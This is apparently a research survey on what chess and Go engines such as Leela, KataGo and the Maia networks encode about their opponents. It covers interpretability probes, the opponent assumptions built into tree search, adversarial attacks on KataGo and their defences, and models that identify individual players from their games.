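Probing and patching both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) took a more open-ended approach with a newer Leela network. They trained substitute layers that approximate the network's computation using thousands of features, only 30 of which are active on any one square. They then worked out what individual features respond to and checked these descriptions with explicit chess rules.

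Several of the features concern the opponent. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its description, and recall is the share of squares fitting the description on which the feature is active.

| Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares where the opponent's rook or queen could soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
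| Squares that an opposing rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |

The low recall means that each feature captures only part of its concept. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network splits such concepts among many narrower features.

They tested the rook feature in a position where White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Black has a rook on f7, but Black's own knight on g7 blocks it from defending the pawn. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.75%. When the researchers copied the rook feature's activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook did defend the pawn, the probability dropped to 9.32%.

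This result bears on the puzzle about the second move. If the rook covered h7, Black could answer the queen's capture by taking the queen. Copying the feature in effect gives the opponent a good reply instead of removing one, and it made White's move less likely. That fits the second suggestion by Jenner and colleagues, that hiding a reply may do nothing while adding one should do harm. But this is only one position, and the feature encodes which squares a rook covers, not a prediction that Black will use the rook to take the queen.

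There is less evidence for features that represent replies themselves. Lin and colleagues trace the features that most affect the probability of a given move. In one position, the network correctly prefers a knight sacrifice, and they report that it takes into account "plausible opponent replies" such as a queen move to e7. In another, White gives up a knight on g6 before a rook mates on h4, and the active features include the black pawn's cover of g6 and the rook's later attack from h4. The pawn's cover indicates only that a capture is possible. "Plausible replies" would be closer to a prediction of the opponent's move, but this is the researchers' reading of a complicated set of features in a single position.

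*Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. Many of the resulting features correspond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and activate most strongly on the squares involved. These features also describe arrangements of pieces without reference to who is playing.

### When caution overrides the solution

A network can represent the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off Leela's later layers one by one and recorded the move the network would choose at each depth. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds of cases, Leela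 chose a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The machinery for looking ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe read the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and the connection in L12H12 still mattered. To see what changed in the late layers, the researchers used scores for concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each layer, they calculated the expected change in a concept if the network played from that layer's move probabilities:

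Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it),

where π(m) is the probability of move m and c is the concept's score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats against the opponent. Later layers put increasing weight on keeping their own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then estimated which direction of change in the activations would make Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also helped on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

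The method finds a direction that changes which moves Leela prefers. Such a direction need not encode the opponent's threats, so this result doesn't show that Leela overestimates its opponent. Pushing Leela away from concern for its own king's safety also helped, as did pushing it towards attacking the opponent's king. A general preference for safe moves explains all of these results. Sandmann and colleagues describe this preference as a habit that makes sense in most positions but fails in puzzles where the best move looks reckless.

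Lin and colleagues found something similar in the position with the mate on h7. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. They argue that the pawn made White's defences look stable and so favoured a cautious move. In both studies, information about possible threats changes what the network plays, and those threats come from the position alone.

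### The best reply or this opponent's reply?

All these experiments take the opponent's reply from the principal variation, so the reply that probes can read is the best one by construction. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption explicitly in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained a video-generating model on chess puzzles to draw the next several moves for both sides, and defined the opponent's move as "its best reply". With the same amount of training, predicting several moves together made the first one more accurate, even if the later moves were not used. Predicting the best reply is evidently useful, but a network can do it with no information about the opponent, by working out what it would play from the other side of the board.

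An opponent who makes mistakes won't always play the strongest reply. Suppose White can play either a solid move, which scores 0.6 on average against anyone, or a trap, which scores 0.9 if Black falls for it and 0.3 if Black finds the right answer. An expert falls for it 10% of the time, so the trap scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 on average, and White should play the solid move. A beginner falls for it 70% of the time, which raises the trap's average score to 0.72, so White should play the trap. Black's strongest reply is the same in both cases, so a network that represented only that reply would play the solid move against both opponents.

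To test whether a network represents the opponent's likely reply or only the strongest one, researchers could hold the position fixed and vary the opponent. They would need many positions where a trap would work against a beginner but not an expert, and a network that receives information about the opponent, such as a rating or a record of earlier games. They would train a probe on the network's activations to predict the reply each opponent actually makes, then test it on opponents it had not seen. If the probe predicted the strongest reply regardless of the opponent, the network would be representing the position. If the predictions changed with the opponent, the next step would be patching. Copying activations from a game against the beginner into a game against the expert should make the network set the trap.

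A good control would be the move the network itself would play as Black. Only replies that differ from that move can show that the network represents a player unlike itself.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied could not pass this test. Its original input included the seven previous positions, but they retrained it to work without this history because believable histories for the altered boards would have been difficult to invent. The retrained network receives only the current board and a few facts such as castling rights, so its activations in a given position are identical whoever the opponent is.

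The original version, which Sandmann and colleagues used for most of their experiments, does get a little evidence about the opponent, because its input includes seven earlier positions, which show the opponent's last four moves. Jenner and colleagues found that changing this history usually made no significant difference to the output but sometimes made a large one, for reasons they could not identify. Researchers could look for positions that arise both after four good moves by the opponent and after four poor ones, and check whether the decoded reply differs. However, four moves are little evidence of a player's skill, and training on games against itself would have done little to reward Leela for inferring it.

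Networks that take the players' ratings as input are better suited to the experiment. Litman has done half of it with Maia-3, raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 while keeping the boards and the network's weights fixed. The attention heads that mattered for choosing a fork shifted 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper, depending on the piece. But the rating that Litman describes sets how skilfully the network should play. A test for an opponent model would keep that rating fixed and change only the opponent's.

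## What does an engine trained by self-play assume about its opponent?

The experiments on looking ahead left out the tree search that engines such as Leela and AlphaZero use in ordinary play. The way this search chooses moves for the opponent amounts to an assumption about the opponent. Programmers wrote that assumption into the search, so researchers can identify it without a probe.

### One network for both sides

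*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's search as a series of simulated games that the engine plays against itself. A neural network evaluates each new position, with a loss counting as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. The search uses the same network on the opponent's turns, so it first explores the replies that the engine would consider in the opponent's place.

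Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write out the rule that such engines use to decide which move to explore next. At the engine's own turns, the search takes the move c with the highest

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)),

and at the opponent's turns, it takes the move with the lowest

V(c) − α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

- V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, always from the engine's point of view.
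- P(c) is the probability that the policy network gives to c.
- N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, including the current one, and n(c) is the number examined after c.
- α is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far for the player to move. The second is larger for moves that the network recommends but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. After the last simulation, the engine usually plays the move it explored most.

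The opponent's goal enters only through the switch from highest to lowest, which programmers often implement by flipping a sign. For example, in the MuZero pseudocode that davidADSP (2019) excerpted on GitHub, one line adds the value at one player's positions and subtracts it at the other's. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns for itself how moves change the position, but the assumption that the opponent wants to win is written into the code rather than learned by the network.

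MuZero's version of the rule, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaces α with a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. With enough simulations, this kind of search converges to the minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly.

The search therefore models the opponent as having the exact opposite goal to the engine's and evaluating positions as the engine does. The first assumption is correct in chess and Go, but the second is correct only in self-play. Conventional engines rely on similar assumptions. The 2016 version of Stockfish, for example, used minimax search with a hand-designed evaluation function.

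### A trap and a safe draw

Suppose an engine can choose between two moves. Move A leads to a draw if the opponent replies correctly, but 30% of human opponents reply with an error that loses. Move B leads to a draw whatever the opponent replies. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, A is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 on average against these humans, and B is worth 0.

The search rates them almost equally. Say the network gives the correct reply to A a probability of 0.95 and the error 0.05, and α is 1. After 100 simulations beyond A, of which 99 tried the correct reply and one the error, the rule gives

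- correct reply: 0 − 0.95 × 10/100 = −0.095
- error: 1 − 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.75

The search takes the lower number and explores the correct reply again. The single visit to the error leaves the average value of A at about 0.01, and this average falls towards 0 as the search continues.

Correcting the network's probabilities would hardly help. If the network gave the error its true human frequency of 0.3, the search would visit it about twice in the first 100 simulations and rarely after that, because P(c) affects only which replies the search tries first. To value A at 0.3, the search would have to sample the opponent's replies as often as the opponent actually plays them, instead of looking for the best one.

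Ignoring the 0.3 does not lower the engine's worst-case result. In a two-player zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) with perfect information, the opponent's mistakes can only help the engine, so a move's minimax value is the least the engine can score after that move if it keeps playing correctly. An engine that relies on mistakes can lose this guarantee, as with the earlier trap that worked against a beginner but not against an expert.

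In a cooperative game, an engine can do worse when its partner doesn't reply as expected. Suppose a joint plan scores 10 if the partner does its part and 0 otherwise, while working alone scores 6. An engine that expects its partner to act as a copy of itself would choose the joint plan. If a new partner does its part only half the time, the plan averages 5, less than the engine would score alone. Agents trained by self-play can fail in this way with unfamiliar partners.

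With three players, one player's mistake can benefit either of the other two. For example, if correct play would split a prize equally, the second player's blunder might give it all to the third, leaving the first with nothing despite having made no mistake. The engine also can no longer represent the other players' goals by flipping the sign of its own value.

*Know your Enemy* (2023) uses opponent models to guide search in Pommerman, a four-player game in which players place bombs. One version of the search uses the models to choose every opponent's moves, and may never find the best strategy if the models differ from the real opponents. Another version explores the moves of one selected opponent, reversing the sign of the value as usual, and uses the models to choose the others' moves. However, *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a survey, recounts an argument by Baier and Kaisers that in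 multiplayer games an agent's own actions often affect its score much more than accurate predictions of its opponents do.

### An adversary that plays Go badly

The worst-case guarantee holds for exact minimax values, but real engines only estimate them. Wang and colleagues tested how wrong these estimates could be in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its network has an extra output that learns to predict the next move of its opponent, which is also KataGo, but this output is used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

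The researchers trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the goal was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. In its search, it chose its own moves by the usual rule but sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. The adversary therefore had a model of its particular opponent, which KataGo lacked. This model was exact when KataGo played without search, but underestimated KataGo when it searched.

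The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then blocked this strategy by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a second adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. But the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

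The adversary did much worse against other superhuman engines, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it was often wrong about what these engines would play. The strategy transferred much better when people played it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

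### Defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to train it against the attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network, even when that network used only 32 simulations per move. After further training against networks with this defence, the adversary won 47% of games against the later network at 4,096 simulations per move.

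In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended engine.

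| Defended engine | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
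| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Where an engine appears twice in the table, the two results come from different adversaries. Every attack except the one in the first row uses a ring of stones. The first-row attack induces KataGo to give away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games against the engine with nine rounds of training won only 4% once that engine used 4,096 simulations. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. But protection against one ring didn't extend to slightly different rings, which humans find about equally easy to handle.

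Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, their measure of the attack's success fell from 70.4% with a purely convolutional network to 23.9%. But they trained both networks on human games and did not train a new adversary against either. This is weak evidence of a lasting defence, because a fixed attack is easier to defend against than an adversary trained against the new network.

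*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (late 2025) still listed these exploits among the known flaws of AlphaZero-style agents. Stronger KataGo networks were released on the project's training site in March and April 2026. The earlier networks were vulnerable even though they were already very strong in ordinary games, so the new networks' greater strength is little reason to expect them to be immune.

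### Wrong about the opponent or wrong about the board?

KataGo's lack of an opponent model might seem to explain these defeats. KataGo treats a weak and very peculiar player as a copy of itself and carries nothing over from one game to the next. A person who kept losing large rings of stones to the same opponent would soon start to watch for rings.

But KataGo's mistake differs from the one in the trap example, where the search correctly values A as a draw and misses only the chance that a human will go wrong. KataGo misjudges its position even against perfect play. For most of a losing game, it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often its evaluation reflects the danger only one move before the capture. Capturing the ring is a strong move for any opponent, including another copy of KataGo. KataGo could therefore avoid the loss by evaluating the ring accurately, without any information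 about its opponent.

The effect of extra search supports this explanation. When KataGo searched more, the original adversary won less often and KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately, even though its search makes the same assumption about the opponent however long it runs. The activations also suggest that the error comes from how KataGo reads the board. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which completes the ring in one and breaks it in the other. A few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) in layer 26 differed sharply between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. The researchers did not patch these activations, so the evidence that the activations cause the error is only correlational.

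In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the defences, KataGo's developer attributes the error to the rarity of rings in self-play games. What the network learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to rings well enough. The attack with the two stones also seems to exploit a misreading of the board. The developer found that the network's outputs in those positions don't change when the rule against repetition changes, although that rule decides the game.

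The assumption about the opponent still matters, but mainly during training. Two copies of KataGo rarely steer each other into large rings, so self-play rarely tests whether the network evaluates them correctly. Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play against an identical opponent a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. They suggest training methods that use more varied strategies. Such methods could fix the evaluation without giving the engine any representation of its opponents.

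### Agents that use themselves as a model of others

An agent can also use its own policy to learn about another player. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent infers another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made the agent itself act the same way.

The agent's network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. It outputs move probabilities and a value. To interpret the other player's action, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimated goal, z, to make the observed action a more likely:

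z ← z + η × ∇ log π(a | s, z, g)

Here π(a | s, z, g) is the probability that the agent's own policy would choose a in the other player's position s, if z were its own goal and g the goal of the player it faced. The agent sets g to its real goal. The gradient ∇ gives the change in z that raises the log probability fastest, and η sets the step size. The network's weights change only at the end of the game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

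Suppose the possible goals are orange, cyan and red coins, and the other player steps left. If the agent would step left with probability 0.7 when seeking orange, 0.2 when seeking cyan and 0.1 when seeking red, the update shifts z, the agent's weights on the other player's possible goals, towards orange. The agent starts each game with equal weight on every goal, and in most experiments makes ten such updates after each action it observes. When it chooses its own move, it uses only the goal with the most weight.

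The researchers tested the method in three small grid games, against agents with no model of the other player and agents trained to predict the other player's next action.

- *Coins.* Two partners collect coins of three colours, and each has one colour as a goal. Their shared reward is the square of the number collected in one partner's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Self Other-Modeling earned the most, apart from an agent that was told its partner's colour.
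- *Recipes.* Two rivals compete for scarce ingredients. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the other methods.
- *Doors.* One player must stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. The method still did best on average, but by a smaller margin.

Across the games, the agent settled on the correct goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these correct inferences came within the first five steps.

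The coin game also shows that an agent can predict its partner's actions without using its partner's goal. Agents trained to predict their partner's next action were right about half the time, but this did not help them choose which coins to take. They collected as many coins of the useless third colour as of their partner's colour. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more of their partner's colour than of the third.

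This is explicit goal attribution, but the designers supplied the list of possible goals and the input that holds the estimate, so it does not show that agents come to represent goals without such help. The method also assumes that the other player pursues a goal just as the agent would. Raileanu and colleagues leave other kinds of players, and players not met in training, to future work.

The update also treats the other player as knowing the agent's real goal, because the agent enters that goal as g. In these games, neither player is told the other's goal. If a partner wrongly thinks the agent is collecting red coins and moves to help, the agent cannot represent that mistake and may draw the wrong conclusion about what the partner wants.

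## What do models trained on human games learn about individual players?

Engines that learn by self-play only play copies of themselves, so their training does little to reward encoding how players differ. Training a network to predict human moves rewards this strongly, because a beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. Such a network can use the same architecture as AlphaZero, but it is trained on positions from human games to raise the probability of the move the person made, whether or not it was good. The data contain moves, results and ratings but no comments, so whatever the network learns about people comes from how people play.

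### From nine networks to one

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which learns from human games on the website Lichess instead of from self-play, as AlphaZero does, and uses no tree search. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.) Because the networks learn independently, the 1300 network might find a good move that the 1400 network misses.

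*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. It matched 53.3% of human moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network and 44.5% for the best version of Leela, which is not trained to imitate people. Its predictions also changed more consistently with rating. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

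For each rating band, Maia-2 learns an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that band. The ratings then affect the queries in its attention layers, which determine what information each part of the network collects from the others:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

Here Q is the ordinary query, e_a and e_o are the embeddings for the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a learned matrix. Given the same board, the network can therefore combine different features for different players.

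Changing the rating of the player to move changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing only the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. Maia-2 has thus learned to predict that people play somewhat differently against stronger and weaker opponents. It could do this through a direct association between the opponent's rating and certain moves, without modeling what players think of their opponents.

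*Chessformer* introduced Maia-3 in May 2026. The model matched 57.1% of human moves with 79 million parameters. The previous best model, Allie, matched 55.9% with 355 million parameters and a search. Maia-3 represents a player's rating by mixing only two learned embeddings, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, in proportion to the rating. For a player rated 1500, the mix is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Maia-3 attaches both players' mixed embeddings to each of the 64 squares before the first layer.

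No model can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because even the same person may play different moves in the same position. Maia-3's accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for players with low and intermediate ratings.

### What a higher rating changes inside the network

Tang and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2's activations just before and just after the layers that receive the players' ratings. After these layers, the probes predicted Stockfish's evaluation of the position more accurately when the rating input was higher. They predicted simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, about equally well at every rating. The probes also predicted the evaluation less accurately after these layers than before them, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human imperfection.

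The experiment in which Litman varied Maia-3's rating input, from September 2026, shows where in the network such changes happen. It used a version with 23 million parameters and 500 forks for each of four pieces, all attacking the king and queen at once. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed the output of each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the fork's score changed. The average depth of the computation is then

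Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

summed over all heads. For example, suppose a head in layer 2 always has an effect of 0.6, while the effect of a head in layer 5 grows from 0.2 to 0.8. The average depth rises from 2.75 to 3.71, even though the early head contributes as much as before.

The shift of 0.5 to 0.9 layers in Maia-3 came about in a similar way. In positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, the average depth increased at all 18 steps, most of all for knight forks. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant contribution throughout. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

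A higher rating also raises the probability the network gives the fork, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the network's top-ranked blunders moved deeper too, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even as their probability fell. The shift doesn't simply depend on how far ahead a player must look either, since checkmates in three moves shifted no more than checkmates in one. The rating input therefore seems to change how the network computes moves in general, with an especially large change for knight forks. This pattern would be unexpected in a network that first found a strong player's move and then added random errors for weaker players.

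### Inferring skill from the moves

The Maia networks receive the players' ratings, so these experiments show how the networks use information about skill but not that they can recognise skill themselves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million Lichess games. The models received no board, rules or ratings, so they could infer a player's skill only from the game records.

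Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish games where White was rated below 1550 from games where White was rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, which has 50 million parameters, and 69.3% of the time on a randomly initialised copy, so the moves themselves reveal a good deal about White's skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) likewise sorted players into seven skill groups from the first 16 moves of a game, eight by each side, using models that only track short sequences of moves. Its accuracy was up to 31.7%, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

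To test whether the network uses its encoding of skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. Adding this difference to the activations should make the network predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The network then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win.

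| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Changing the encoding therefore changed the strength of play. Subtracting skill might have damaged the network, although over 98% of its moves were still legal. Damage can't explain why adding skill raised its score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that after 20 random moves, the network predicts the poor moves that usually follow a bad start. In support of this, a probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill.

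Training on human games should favour encoding an agent type, because players vary, their skill affects the correct prediction, and their earlier moves give evidence of that skill.

It is less clear whether the network encodes each player's skill or the overall level of the game. Players in most Lichess games have similar ratings, so "White is strong" and "this is a high-level game" are nearly always true together. Games between a strong and a weak player could distinguish the two. If the network encodes each player's skill separately, some change to its activations should improve the moves it predicts for White without improving those it predicts for Black.

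### Models of one player

Two players with the same rating can play very differently. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 people, who each had at least 20,000 games. The personal networks predicted their players' moves with accuracy 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the Maia network for the nearest rating.

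This method needs a lot of data. With 1,000 games from a player, the extra training lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network fitted the small sample too closely. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.0% with 5,000 games, and from 52.8% to 58.0% with 40,000.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed per player to about 20. They first trained Maia-2 on many players with long histories, called prototypes, and gave each one an embedding. A second network then compared a new player's games with the prototypes' games. The new player's embedding started as a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' embeddings, and training on the 20 games adjusted only this embedding. Most of what the model predicts about a new player therefore comes from other people who play similarly. Accuracy rose to 53.2%, from 51.5%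 for the original Maia-2.

The strongest players are harder to model. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 new embeddings for 16 famous players, including Fischer and Kasparov, but its average accuracy in matching their moves rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that move matching is a poor measure of style because it penalises natural variation. When they added search, accuracy fell to 26.3%, but the model's overall distribution of moves became more like the player's. They caution that this may partly be because search smoothed the distribution, not because it captured the player's style.

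### Identifying a player from the moves

Personal networks can also help identify an anonymous player. Researchers run every network on the player's games and pick the one that correctly predicts the most moves. Using 100 games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the right player out of 400 in 98.3% of cases this way.

A network can identify a player almost perfectly while predicting only slightly more of that player's moves than other networks do, because small differences add up over many games. If a player makes 40 moves per game, 100 games contain 4,000 of that player's moves. A network that predicts 55% of them gets 2,200 right, while one that predicts 50% gets 2,000. If the predictions were independent, each total would typically vary by only about 30 by chance, far less than the gap of 200.

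Other methods use one network for all players. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same player get similar lists. It can identify players it never trained on by comparing 100 anonymous games with 100 known ones. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, learn a list of 256 numbers for each player, which controls how strongly a shared network uses various small additions to its weights. Unlike the game lists, these "style vectors" also let the network choose moves in a player's style, and researchers can shift a player's vector towards those of players with a chosen trait.

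| Method | Candidates | Anonymous games | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network for each player, all moves | 400 | 100 | 98.3% |
| A network for each player, without openings | 400 | 100 | 55% |
| A list for each game, all moves | 2,844 | 100 | 98% |
| A list for each game, without openings | 2,844 | 100 | 86% |
| Style vectors | 47,864 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Comparison with prototypes | 1,100 | about 20 | 89% |

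"Without openings" means that researchers removed the first 15 moves by each side. Many people memorise a few openings and repeat them, so these moves can help identify a player. In the 2,844-player test with all moves, a simple method that looked only at five opening moves per game was right 93% of the time.

The method that turns games into lists of numbers detects more than openings and skill. Even without the opening moves, it correctly identified players rated near 1900 92.6% of the time. It identified only 31% of top players. But the lists still reflect opening choices after researchers remove the opening moves, presumably because the opening shapes the rest of the game. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two groups were on average as far apart as the games of different people. The network's representation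 of a player's style therefore partly reflects the kind of position that player tends to reach.

### Does any network encode what a player wanted or overlooked?

The personal networks also predict their player's mistakes better than Maia does. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only blunders (moves that lower the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points), they identified the right player in 98.9% of cases, slightly more often than with all moves. People evidently make characteristic mistakes that a network can learn, which is useful for a coach or for an engine that tries to exploit its opponent. But a network can predict a recurring mistake without representing why the player makes it.

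A player rated 1000 might move a knight and leave the queen open to capture by a distant bishop. A network could predict this error because weak players often make such moves in similar positions. Alternatively, it could fail to compute the bishop's threat when the rating input is low, and so predict the knight move for the same reason the player made it. The network would not represent the player's mistaken view of the board in either case. To attribute a belief to the player, it would have to encode both that the bishop attacks the queen and that the player has missed this.

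The probe results on Maia-2 are consistent with the network reproducing a player's oversight. When the network is given a low rating, probes recover the evaluation of the position less accurately from its later layers, while the layers before the rating input contain the same evaluation at every rating. But these probes measured evaluations over many positions and could not identify a specific threat that a player missed. Better probes are difficult to train because Lichess records the moves people played, not what they saw or intended.

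Earlier moves could provide some of the missing evidence. A player who has just moved a rook out of that bishop's path has probably noticed the bishop, but the same position could arise in another game without any sign that the player has noticed it. Maia-3 receives seven earlier positions, so its predictions could differ between the two games even if the ratings are the same. If they did, researchers could patch activations from the first game into the second. If those activations encode what the player has noticed, the patch should make every move that ignores the bishop less likely without changing the probability of unrelated errors.

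The evidence about goals has a similar gap. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. *Chessformer* points out that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play, which could explain the improvement, but so could a habit of moving the same piece several times in a row. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look for games in which a player is bringing a knight towards a particular square and the opponent blocks the route. A network that encodes the player's goal should predict another route to the same square, while one that only continues recent patterns would be less likely to.

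## What changes when an engine is built to exploit its opponent?

An engine that treats every opponent as its equal misses points that a weaker player would give away. Trying to win those points is risky. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper against the earlier player who chooses rock half the time earns 0.25 points per round, while the equilibrium strategy earns 0. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

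A more cautious player could choose paper with probability p and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy. This gains p/4 per round if the opponent keeps the habit and loses p if the opponent switches to scissors, so it improves on equilibrium play only if the opponent is more than four times as likely to keep the habit as to switch.

A better compromise is to play rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time and scissors never. This gains 1/6 of a point per round against the habit, and no opponent can win more than 1/3 of a point per round from it. The simple mixture needs p = 2/3 to gain as much, and then risks losing 2/3 of a point per round. Keeping some rock halves the risk for the same gain because rock beats scissors, which beats paper.

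### Contempt: one number for the opponent

Many chess engines have a "contempt" setting, which makes draws less attractive against a weaker player. In Leela's version (Lc0, 2023), the user enters the rating difference between the players. Leela's value network estimates the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and the setting shifts these towards the stronger side before the search uses them.

Suppose one move leads to a dead drawn endgame and another to a complicated position that each side would win 30% of the time if the players were equally strong. Both are worth 0.5. If the engine is rated much higher than its opponent, the estimate for the complicated position might become 50% wins, 35% draws and 15% losses, which is worth 0.675, while the endgame stays close to 0.5. The engine therefore chooses the complicated position. The policy network's probabilities don't change, so the recommended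 minimum for Lc0 is a search of 10,000 positions per move to get the full effect.

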